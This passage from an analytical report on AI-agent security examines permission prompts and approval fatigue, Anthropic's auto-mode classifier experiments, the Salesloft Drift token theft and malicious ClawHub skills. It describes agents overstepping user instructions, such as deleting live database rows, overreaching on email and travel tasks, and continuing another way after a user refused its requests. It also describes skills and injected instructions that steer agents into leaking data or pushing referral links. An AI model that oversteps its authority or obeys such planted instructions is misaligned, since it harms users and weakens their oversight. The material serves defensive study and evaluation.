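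4. They searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Malpedia, a reference site on malware and attackers, quotes Google's assessment that harvesting credentials was the main aim.
5. By 28 August, Salesforce and Salesloft had revoked Drift's access, and Drift was gone from Salesforce's marketplace, as Çelebi (2025) reported.

On the same day, Google's investigators found that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. Larsen, Lin and colleagues advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025).

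Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later report by The Hacker News. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March* names Google, Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among the victims. Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so inexperience with security is an unlikely explanation.

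The model played no part in the theft. The tokens worked without it, so the attackers did not need to inject a prompt or change a setting in any customer's chat agent. They also did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). The breach would therefore not qualify for ROGUE-AI's catalogue, although it harmed more organizations than most of the incidents that qualify.

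The first failures were Salesloft's. In September 2025 CyberScoop reported that the company had still not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. The tokens were also too powerful, because they allowed bulk exports and worked for whoever held them, while a sales chatbot only needs to look up and update contacts. Customers may have been able to restrict what Drift could read, though it is unclear from the published accounts how well Drift would have worked with less access. Customers also made the mistake of keeping passwords and cloud keys in Salesforce records, where the attackers could find them.

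The case also shows the limits of the advice to replace static keys with OAuth, since Drift already used OAuth. Ganesan proposes keeping each agent's key in secure hardware and tying its tokens to that key, so that a stolen token would be useless on another machine. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, and an attacker who controlled Drift's own servers might still have been able to send requests from there.

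### Is "configuration" a cause?

A setting can cause harm. If the shop's agent deletes orders because someone gave it permission to delete, withholding that permission would have prevented the loss. But this doesn't establish who should have changed the setting, and the word "misconfiguration" suggests that it was the customer.

That suggestion is wrong for the coding agents in build systems, because the vendors chose the settings and used them themselves. It is also wrong for anyone who used OpenClaw's Docker setup as supplied. In the Drift breach, the decisive credentials were stored on a supplier's servers, where customers could neither see nor protect them.

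OpenClaw's maintainers could reply that no default suits everyone. A personal agent is less useful if its owner can't reach it from a phone, and the project warns people about the risks during installation. Users also know things that developers can't, such as which mailbox matters and whether a machine stores payroll data. Defaults can only partly prevent users' mistakes, such as picking a one-letter password or publishing a working key.

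Makers have good reason to expect that many people will keep the default settings. Hinton describes Censys data on Cleo, a file-transfer product. A median of 1.9 percent of servers upgraded each month until a critical flaw became public, when the rate rose to 38.4 percent. Updating is not the same as changing a setting, but both are optional work for busy administrators. A safe default protects people who never change their settings, and the maker has to choose it only once.

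Users and makers share responsibility for weakened settings more evenly. The user makes the change, but once half of active users have written allow-rules, the maker can expect others to do the same. Anthropic knew how common the broadest rules were, so it could make auto mode ignore them. OpenClaw could likewise have rejected one-letter passwords and suggested only the safer connection in its error message. The law may or may not require such measures.

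Incident reports would be more useful if, instead of "misconfigured", they gave what the setting was at the time, who had set it, and whether the product offered a narrower option that would still have worked. ROGUE-AI's cases of unchecked authority show why this matters, because an administrator who had switched approvals off needs different advice from one whose harness never offered them.

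## Do permission prompts protect users?

Permission prompts protect the bicycle shop only if whoever sees them reads them, understands them and sometimes refuses. Android phones relied on users to do this long before agents did, and most ignored the early warnings. Prompts that appeared while people were using an app gave them a more meaningful choice. But agents show prompts far more often than phones do. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, fewer than one in seven refused a plainly dangerous command.

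### Android's warnings before installation

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users, 17.5 percent of whom said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people choose and install a coupon app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it.

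Few people understood the warnings either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents (3 percent) correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but people also did badly on an easier test. When the researchers asked 25 people whether an app on their own phone could send text messages, nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

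Android showed these warnings for about 90 percent of apps, and three participants said they used to read them but had stopped. The wording also described resources, such as "full Internet access", and left users to work out what could go wrong. Felt and colleagues recommended stating the risk instead and hiding warnings about harmless permissions. But 5 of the 25 participants knew about the warnings and understood them fairly well. Such users could warn others in reviews, which most people read.

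### Asking while the app is in use

One alternative was to ask when an app requested the data. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people phones that logged every permission use for a week. About 75 percent of uses happened when nothing on the phone indicated that the app was running. Participants later reviewed screenshots of what they had been doing when 423 of the requests occurred, and said they would have blocked 35 percent of those requests.

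But Android could not have prompted users every time. Even if it had done so only when an app obtained sensitive data, such as the user's location or text messages, each person would have faced about 5,100 prompts a day. Prompting only the first time is also a problem, because someone who shares their location while using a map may not expect the app to keep collecting it with the screen off.

Android 6.0 asked users for a permission when an app first needed it, and let them refuse it and still keep the app. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people on their own phones for six weeks. Participants granted 84 percent of requests, but refused the microphone more than twice as often as the calendar (23 percent against 10 percent). Their reasons often concerned whether the app should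 need the permission, so many were thinking about the request.

Right after granting a permission, participants were comfortable with about 90 percent of their choices. At the end of the study, they were not at all comfortable with 29 percent of the access they were asked about. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later questions also covered apps installed before the study. The later questions also named specific data, such as pictures, while the earlier ones named only the permission, such as storage. People may therefore be comfortable with a permission's name but not with everything it covers. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which combined interviews with surveys of 1,559 users, likewise found several common misunderstandings about the newer prompts.

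Expectations also mattered in a larger study, *A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), which followed 1,719 people in ten countries for 30 days. According to the University of Toronto's *Smartphones and privacy*, users were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they didn't expect, and an explanation from the app halved the refusal rate. Explanations help honest developers, but dishonest developers can write convincing ones too.

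These studies support the move away from installation warnings, since people distinguished between requests, which they had rarely done before. However, the studies measured choices and comfort, so they cannot show whether fewer people had their data misused. Google eventually stopped relying on the prompt alone to protect text messages and limited which apps could request access to them.

### Why agents make the problem worse

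A phone typically asks once per app for each permission. A coding agent may ask before each command, which Anthropic says can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. After enough similar requests, people stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Forty-eight percent reported reading requests carefully, 21 percent reported approving them by default, and 34 percent reported becoming less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

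*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear, for example because it named a script without showing its contents.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

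In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment comparing people with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

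The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6 percent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

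Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed, about 5 percent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were apparently also hard for people. Having these testers check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the mix of testers may also have changed. People who approve everything get through prompts faster, so they may be over-represented among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized where the dangerous prompt appeared.

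The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so a developer working on a live product would probably be more careful. However, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. Even if developers blocked dangers at four times the testers' rate, they would have blocked about 54 percent, well below auto mode. The experiment is therefore good evidence that users answering permission prompts as they normally do catch fewer obvious dangers than this classifier, but weak evidence for the exact size of the gap.

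Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked in the experiment. Without those figures the comparison is incomplete, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The company was justifying a new default that lets customers run its agent for longer without interruption, so it had a reason to choose a test that auto mode would pass.

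### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's usage data show that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. The high approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if 99 percent of requested commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of them. The rejection rate for plans shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. It doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in plans, since a developer may reject a plan for being slow or badly designed.

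The comparison of harm is more relevant because it covers what agents did in real use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for severity. Harm that was at least this severe and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

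These are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions but 2.6 percent of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in about 0.06 percent of all sessions in both groups, and auto mode would have no advantage. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the difference between these shares. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates needed to compare the two modes across all sessions.

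Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different skills and tasks. Many users had written broad allow-rules, so many manual sessions probably included commands that nobody reviewed. If the scoring model tended to miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it would have overlooked some of the harm that auto mode allowed. The gap held at every level of severity, which is encouraging, but a selection effect could also produce that result.

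### People did better in an independent test

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much higher refusal rates. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones.

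The participants saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and knew what the agent was supposed to do. They were also judging a different kind of risk. 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach, while only 21 percent let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. The results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show that people can be useful reviewers when they understand the request and have seen few others.

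In a second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the user. Those 10 included all 7 cases of overreach, but users blocked only 53.9 percent of the overreach. If the model had blocked all 10 actions itself, it would have stopped all 7 cases, along with 3 actions that the task required. An automatic reviewer may therefore protect users much less if it refers doubtful actions to them than if it blocks those actions itself, as auto mode usually does.

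A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This group blocked about 40 percent of all overreach, the lowest share of the three, even though it saw fewer prompts than the people who reviewed everything. Fewer prompts evidently do not guarantee more careful decisions.

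### When asking a person works

The timing and content of prompts matter, as well as their number. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated payment agents, assuming that each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 percent of sessions, and most of these attacks involved actions that no longer required approval. The exact rates depend on how much fatigue is assumed, but the simulation shows why it matters which prompts a designer removes.

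The prompts that remain are best used for irreversible actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 percent said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Interviewees also cared about whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups to make deletions recoverable. Ordinary prompts seldom show whether an action can be undone. The bicycle shop could let its agent file messages in folders without approval but require approval before it permanently deletes them or pays a refund.

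A sandbox can make many permission prompts unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. Automatic approval is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

Approving a whole plan also reduces interruptions and shows the user how the steps fit together. But the user approves the plan before the agent has read everything it will encounter. If the shop's manager approves "answer today's refund requests" at nine, she can't account for a hidden instruction in a message that arrives at ten. The harness still has to keep the agent to the plan and ask for approval again when a serious change is necessary.

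A prompt's wording can make a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that could look harmless on their own. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoices into the report. The final prompt is a request to send an ordinary-looking file to an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

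| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

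Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, stating the consequence, may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. The better prompts also took about twice as long as the simplest one, which would be hard to sustain for hundreds of requests a day. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, whereas real users see mostly harmless ones and have less reason to stay alert.

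A refusal also needs a clear effect. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the refusals. A prompt could let the user refuse either a single command or the whole approach behind it.

Permanent permissions can be narrower too. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted permissions with specific limits 3.5 times as often when the interface suggested such limits. With those limits, a careless click on "always allow" applied to only one folder or one group of recipients rather than the whole computer.

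### What a classifier shifts onto the harness maker

When a classifier replaces the permission prompt, the harness maker makes decisions that users used to make, including how cautious to be. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written before the August experiment, described a two-stage classifier in which a quick check flags anything suspicious and a slower check then reconsiders what was flagged.

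| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check reduces wrongful blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic chose the version that interrupts less. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

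The maker also has to define what counts as dangerous. Auto mode came with more than 20 default rules, covering actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data elsewhere. Users can edit the rules and list the systems they trust, but many will keep the defaults.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can check whether an action stays within a budget but can only estimate whether it matches what the user intended. Consistent with this, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work is not clear permission to overwrite its history.

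*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 prompts that deliberately left the scope or risk of a task unclear. Auto mode missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorization, as Yan notes in a review of earlier work. Anthropic's August experiment used plainly dangerous commands, so it did not test this weakness. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that people who already checked every action carefully might be worse off with it.

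A blind spot in a shared default classifier affects everyone who uses it, whereas a tired developer's bad approval affects one project. Attackers can also practise against the classifier, so its maker has to keep testing it. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, the classifier initially missed 12 percent of them, and it missed 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but also missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

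Defaults that suit programmers may not suit the bicycle shop. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control. The shop can't take back a customer's details after they have been emailed, so a harness maker adapting this design for a support desk would need to review every outgoing message.

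## Does store review keep malicious extensions out?

Large marketplaces review extensions before listing them, since users who approve almost every request are safer if dangerous extensions never reach them. Review stops a lot of crude malware, but the few malicious extensions that get through can reach millions of people. Reviewers also have trouble catching extensions that behave well during the check or do harm through words alone.

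### Chrome: quick removals and long survivors

Google vets every new Chrome extension before anyone can install it, but *It's not Easy* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious extensions, notes that harmful ones still get through. The most detailed record of the early years is Google's own *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), which describes WebEval, the company's detection system for the Chrome Web Store. Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10 percent of everything developers submitted. It removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation.

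Jagpal and colleagues reported a 96.5 percent detection rate for WebEval. Google could calculate that rate only from malware that someone eventually recognized, so the true figure was probably lower. Fewer than 100 malicious extensions, about 1 percent of the malware Google found, escaped immediate detection, but they infected over 50 million Chrome users, an average of more than 500,000 per extension.

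Later figures from Hsu and colleagues look much worse. The malicious extensions that Google removed between 2020 and 2023 had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. One of them, TeleApp, lasted 3,105 days, or eight and a half years. These are minimums, because an extension may also have been malicious before its last update.

Much of the gap between 25 minutes and 380 days probably comes from differences in the two teams' data. Google knew about every submission. Hsu and colleagues relied on ChromeStats, which crawls the store once a day, so their data would have missed most extensions that Google removed within minutes. A few very old extensions can also raise an average a great deal without changing the median. Google may well have stopped most malware quickly in both periods while leaving some in the store for years.

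User ratings were little help in spotting the malware that stayed in the store. Among extensions with any ratings, the median score was almost exactly 5 out of 5 for both malicious and ordinary extensions.

Some developers of malicious extensions seem to have adapted to the review. An extension that asks for access to every website gets an in-depth check, and this request was common among ordinary extensions but not malicious ones. A quarter of the malicious extensions instead listed 198 or more separate addresses, often Google's sites for different countries. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the developers did this to avoid the closer check, although large groups of copied extensions exaggerate the pattern.

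Google also seems to have missed an easy way to find copies. Nine screenshot extensions shared background code. Google removed three of them for breaking store policy, on 20 January, 11 February and 17 March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. A search for matching code after the first removal would have flagged the other eight.

### Google Play and the alternatives

Chrome's record can't show how users would have fared without review. Android allows a rough comparison, because people can get apps from Google Play, other markets and websites. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) analysed records from 12 million devices over four months in 2019 to find unwanted apps, a category that includes malware and nuisances such as abusive advertising.

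About 0.6 percent of the apps people installed from Google Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2 percent from alternative markets and 3.8 percent from web downloads. By this measure, alternative markets were about five times as risky as Google Play. The gap is smaller when calculated from shares of installations. Google Play had 87 percent of all installations and 67 percent of the unwanted ones, while alternative markets had 5.7 and 10.4 percent, so an installation from an alternative market was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted.

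Review probably accounts for some of this difference, but people who use other markets may also want riskier apps or live where Google Play is restricted. All the devices belonged to customers of one security company, and Google could remove apps after listing them, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the initial review.

The alternative markets also differed widely. Amazon's and Vivo's were almost as safe as Google Play, so a market can be fairly safe even if the operating system's maker doesn't run it. Users of some other large markets, however, were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app.

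Even so, most unwanted installations came through Google Play, because most installations did. A popular marketplace for agent extensions could cut the risk per extension by four fifths and still be the main source of malicious ones.

### Rule-breaking voice apps, submitted as a test

Records of removed apps leave out the rule-breaking apps that reviewers missed. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, avoided this problem by making apps that they knew broke the rules and submitting them for two voice assistants, Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. Amazon calls these apps skills, but they are different from the instruction packages, also called skills, that agents load.

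Together, the apps violated 55 rules on content and privacy. Some contained advertising or hate speech, and some children's apps asked for personal information.

| Platform and category | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

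Amazon approved 193 of the 234 apps submitted to it on the first attempt. The other 41 passed later, after the team delayed the forbidden response until a user had opened the app several times. Reviewers usually tried fewer than three responses, so they never reached it. Google kept rejecting 233 apps even after the same change.

Amazon also relied heavily on what developers declared about their own apps. One children's app asked for the user's full name, although its developer had stated on a form that it collected no personal information. The stored data showed that a person or an automated tool had entered full names during the review, but Amazon still approved the app. Amazon rejected another app twice for hate speech, giving different reasons, then approved it on the third attempt with the same content.

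The experiment measured how often reviewers missed violations, not how common violations were. Cheng and colleagues examined 755 children's apps already on Alexa and found that 31, about 4 percent, broke the rules. They chose apps with a privacy policy or poor ratings, so the share across the whole category may have been lower. Amazon told them it had since added checks, so the 100 percent approval rate may no longer apply.

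### Why approval can't cover a remote service

Amazon's reviewers also could not inspect an Alexa app's code, because the app runs on a server that its developer chooses. The developer could change that code after approval without submitting it again. The Hacker News reported the same gap in 2021, citing a study of 90,194 Alexa apps by researchers in Germany and the United States.

The bicycle shop's mail tool could have the same problem. Suppose its author runs it as an MCP server on their own machine. The marketplace sends some test requests, gets correct answers and approves the tool. Three months later the author, or someone who has broken into the server, changes the program to keep a copy of every message. The shop has installed nothing new, and the listing and the tool's description haven't changed, so a marketplace that compares today's listing with the approved one would find no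 difference.

A marketplace can narrow this gap by retesting the service at unpredictable times. It can also require a new review whenever the tool's description changes, which would catch an author who replaces a harmless description with a malicious one. But the server could still respond differently to the marketplace's tests than to customers' requests, and neither measure reveals what the server does with the data it receives. One-time approval works better for a package users download, because they can at least get the same files the reviewer checked.

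A downloaded skill loses this advantage if it directs the agent to a website for further instructions. Its publisher can then change what the agent reads without changing the skill. Malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, were doing this in early 2026.

### ClawHub before and after scanning

On 3 February, Underhill (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* that the security company Koi had audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and identified 341 as malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to come from a single campaign, which Koi called ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised them as cryptocurrency wallets, trading bots, YouTube tools and other popular products.

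The attackers kept most of the malware outside the skills and used the skills' documentation to tell users to install it as a "prerequisite". On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive that automated antivirus scanners could not open. On both Windows and Mac, the aim was to install a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Within a week OpenClaw had added automatic scanning by VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with many antivirus engines. *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* (Verma, 2026) describes the process. ClawHub first looks for an exact match for the skill in VirusTotal's database. If there is none, VirusTotal analyses the skill in detail. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated safe, shows a warning on those rated suspicious, and blocks downloads of those rated malicious.

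The detailed analysis uses an AI model. OpenClaw said it uploaded the whole package so that the model could assess what the skill does (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scanning one layer of defence and promised more. ClawHub also introduced a scanner called ClawScan.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then studied the marketplace from February to May 2026. It found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

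| Skill | What it did | What the checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants for TradingView, a site for traders | Sent users to a page that led to password-stealing malware | One passed the automated audit and the other had no verdict, although both used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc |
| omnicogg | Delivered the same malware as earlier campaigns | VirusTotal rated it clean. Its author had added 22 megabytes of filler to the file, and many scanners skip very large files |
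| money-radar | Steered users to financial products that paid its publisher | The skill itself contained no conventional malware |
| letssendit | Had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet | The harm came from a financial scheme |

The first three failures are more embarrassing. More than 300 skills in the original campaign had used the prerequisite trick, so it was well known by May. Researchers at another company, JFrog, had publicly reported omnicogg in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. The store would have removed it sooner if it had handled outside reports better, even without a better scanner.

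money-radar offered advice on banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfer services to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering a question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and the skill instructed it to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the products at any time. A user would have seen what looked like the agent's own recommendation. Some people might call this undisclosed advertising rather than malware, but a user who moved their savings because of it could still lose money.

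letssendit had many agents contribute to the purchase of a new cryptocurrency token. The operator could buy first, at the lowest price, and later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 described how the scheme worked but did not report any losses. Both skills made money from things that people might want an agent to do, such as giving financial advice or making a purchase.

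After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. On 1 June ClawHub announced that Nvidia would help with screening. The drop from 341 malicious skills to five does not measure the effect of the scanning, because Koi counted malicious skills across the whole marketplace, whereas Unit 42 listed only skills that had escaped blocking and did not say how many it had examined. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against these threats, including a product from Koi.

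### Why counts of malicious skills differ so much

Other studies have produced very different rates. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 skills on ClawHub and judged 49 (1.9%) likely to be malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two other sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. Liu, Wang and colleagues had earlier found at least one risky pattern in more than a quarter of the skills they analysed from the same two sites. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites another count by the security company Snyk.

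| Count | Source of skills | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | 2,556 | 49 likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Snyk | ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 confirmed by running them | 0.16% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 31,132 | 8,126 with a risky pattern | 26.1% |

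The last two rows show how much the definition matters. The higher rate is about 160 times the lower one, although the two teams collected their skills only about a month apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted careless code and overly broad access as well as deliberate attacks. Security-testing tools had the highest rate, 67.4 percent, partly because their legitimate work looks dangerous.

Liu, Chen and colleagues required much stronger evidence. They used an automated search for suspicious code and instructions to narrow the 98,380 skills to 4,287. They ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. The sites' operators removed all 157.

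Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so this method misses attacks that take longer to appear. The team re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates it had not confirmed and classed 1.9 percent as missed attacks. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 missed attacks, raising the total to 0.24 percent. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained triggers that did not fire during the test. The paper doesn't establish how many of those would have done harm, so the true rate could be much higher.

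The marketplaces also collect skills differently. Skills.rest and skillsmp.com mostly list skills that their software finds in public GitHub repositories, including many whose authors may never have expected anyone else to install them. ClawHub lists skills that people publish for others to install, which makes it more attractive to attackers.

A single group can also change the rate a lot by uploading copies. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's figure falls to 6 out of 2,522, or 0.24 percent. One group was responsible for 54.1 percent of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. These rates only cover listings, so to estimate a user's risk, researchers would also need to know how many people installed each one.

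Koi found seven times as many malicious skills as *ClawdPwned* did in a similar number of listings, and this difference is harder to explain. ClawHub may have removed part of the campaign between the two audits. Koi could also use links between skills to identify a whole campaign, while a reviewer who checks each skill separately might accept a plausible prerequisite. *ClawdPwned* applied a list of common risks in AI applications, and its malicious examples included a tool for manipulating votes on Reddit, which harms people other than the user.

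### What the 2026 scanner tests show

To compare scanners, Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They took 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. They generated the remaining 3,214 with an AI model, keeping only those whose malicious behaviour they could confirm by running them. The generated skills cover many kinds of attack that are still rare in practice.

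| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Malicious skills from ClawHub caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with an AI model | 98.4% | at least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with an AI model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

(The minimum for Sentry comes from its results on the four most common types of attack.)

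VirusTotal did poorly on the full test but well on the real skills because the real ones were so similar. Of the 703 real skills, 609 delivered malware and 569 came from two accounts. VirusTotal caught 99.3 percent of the skills that delivered malware, but only 9.1 percent of those that stole credentials directly. It would have been a sensible first response to ClawHavoc but a weak defence against later attacks.

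Even VirusTotal's good result probably overstates how well it detects malicious skills. The team found the real malicious skills through public reports, so antivirus companies had often had time to learn about them. VirusTotal's low rate of false alarms is also partly circular, because the harmless skills came from ClawHub's most downloaded listings and had already passed the marketplace's screening, which included VirusTotal.

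The scanners that use AI models caught far more kinds of attack, but they also flagged more harmless skills than a large marketplace could easily handle. Guo and colleagues mention platforms that receive more than 500 new skills a day. If one of those 500 were malicious, Sentry's scanner would probably flag it along with about 117 harmless ones. Someone would have to review the flagged skills every day, or the platform would have to block them all and annoy the authors of the harmless ones. The catch rate alone can be very misleading. Attention Tracker, a general defence against prompt injection, caught every malicious skill in the test but also flagged all 4,000 harmless ones.

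Most scanners had more trouble catching attacks that relied on written instructions alone. AI-Infra-Guard caught 74.8 percent of these, compared with about 99 percent of attacks that used malicious code. It caught 35.8 percent of skills that slanted the agent's answers, as money-radar did, and Cisco's scanner caught 32.1 percent. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6 percent of instruction-only attacks, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest detector as collapsing on them. Sentry's scanner also flagged almost a quarter of popular harmless skills.

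Malicious skills are hard to detect because ordinary skills also contain instructions to adopt a role, make particular recommendations and install things. A scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. "Always use these links" is reasonable in a skill for searching a shop's own catalogue but not in one described as an impartial comparison of banks.

Scanners that don't use an AI model have other gaps. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns without running the skill. It caught 93 percent of attacks that stole data, but only 5 of 12 prompt injections and none of 11 attacks that destroyed files. Deleting files is part of normal cleanup, so the malicious commands looked ordinary. With only 11 file-destroying attacks tested, the true catch rate for them could be as high as about 24 percent.

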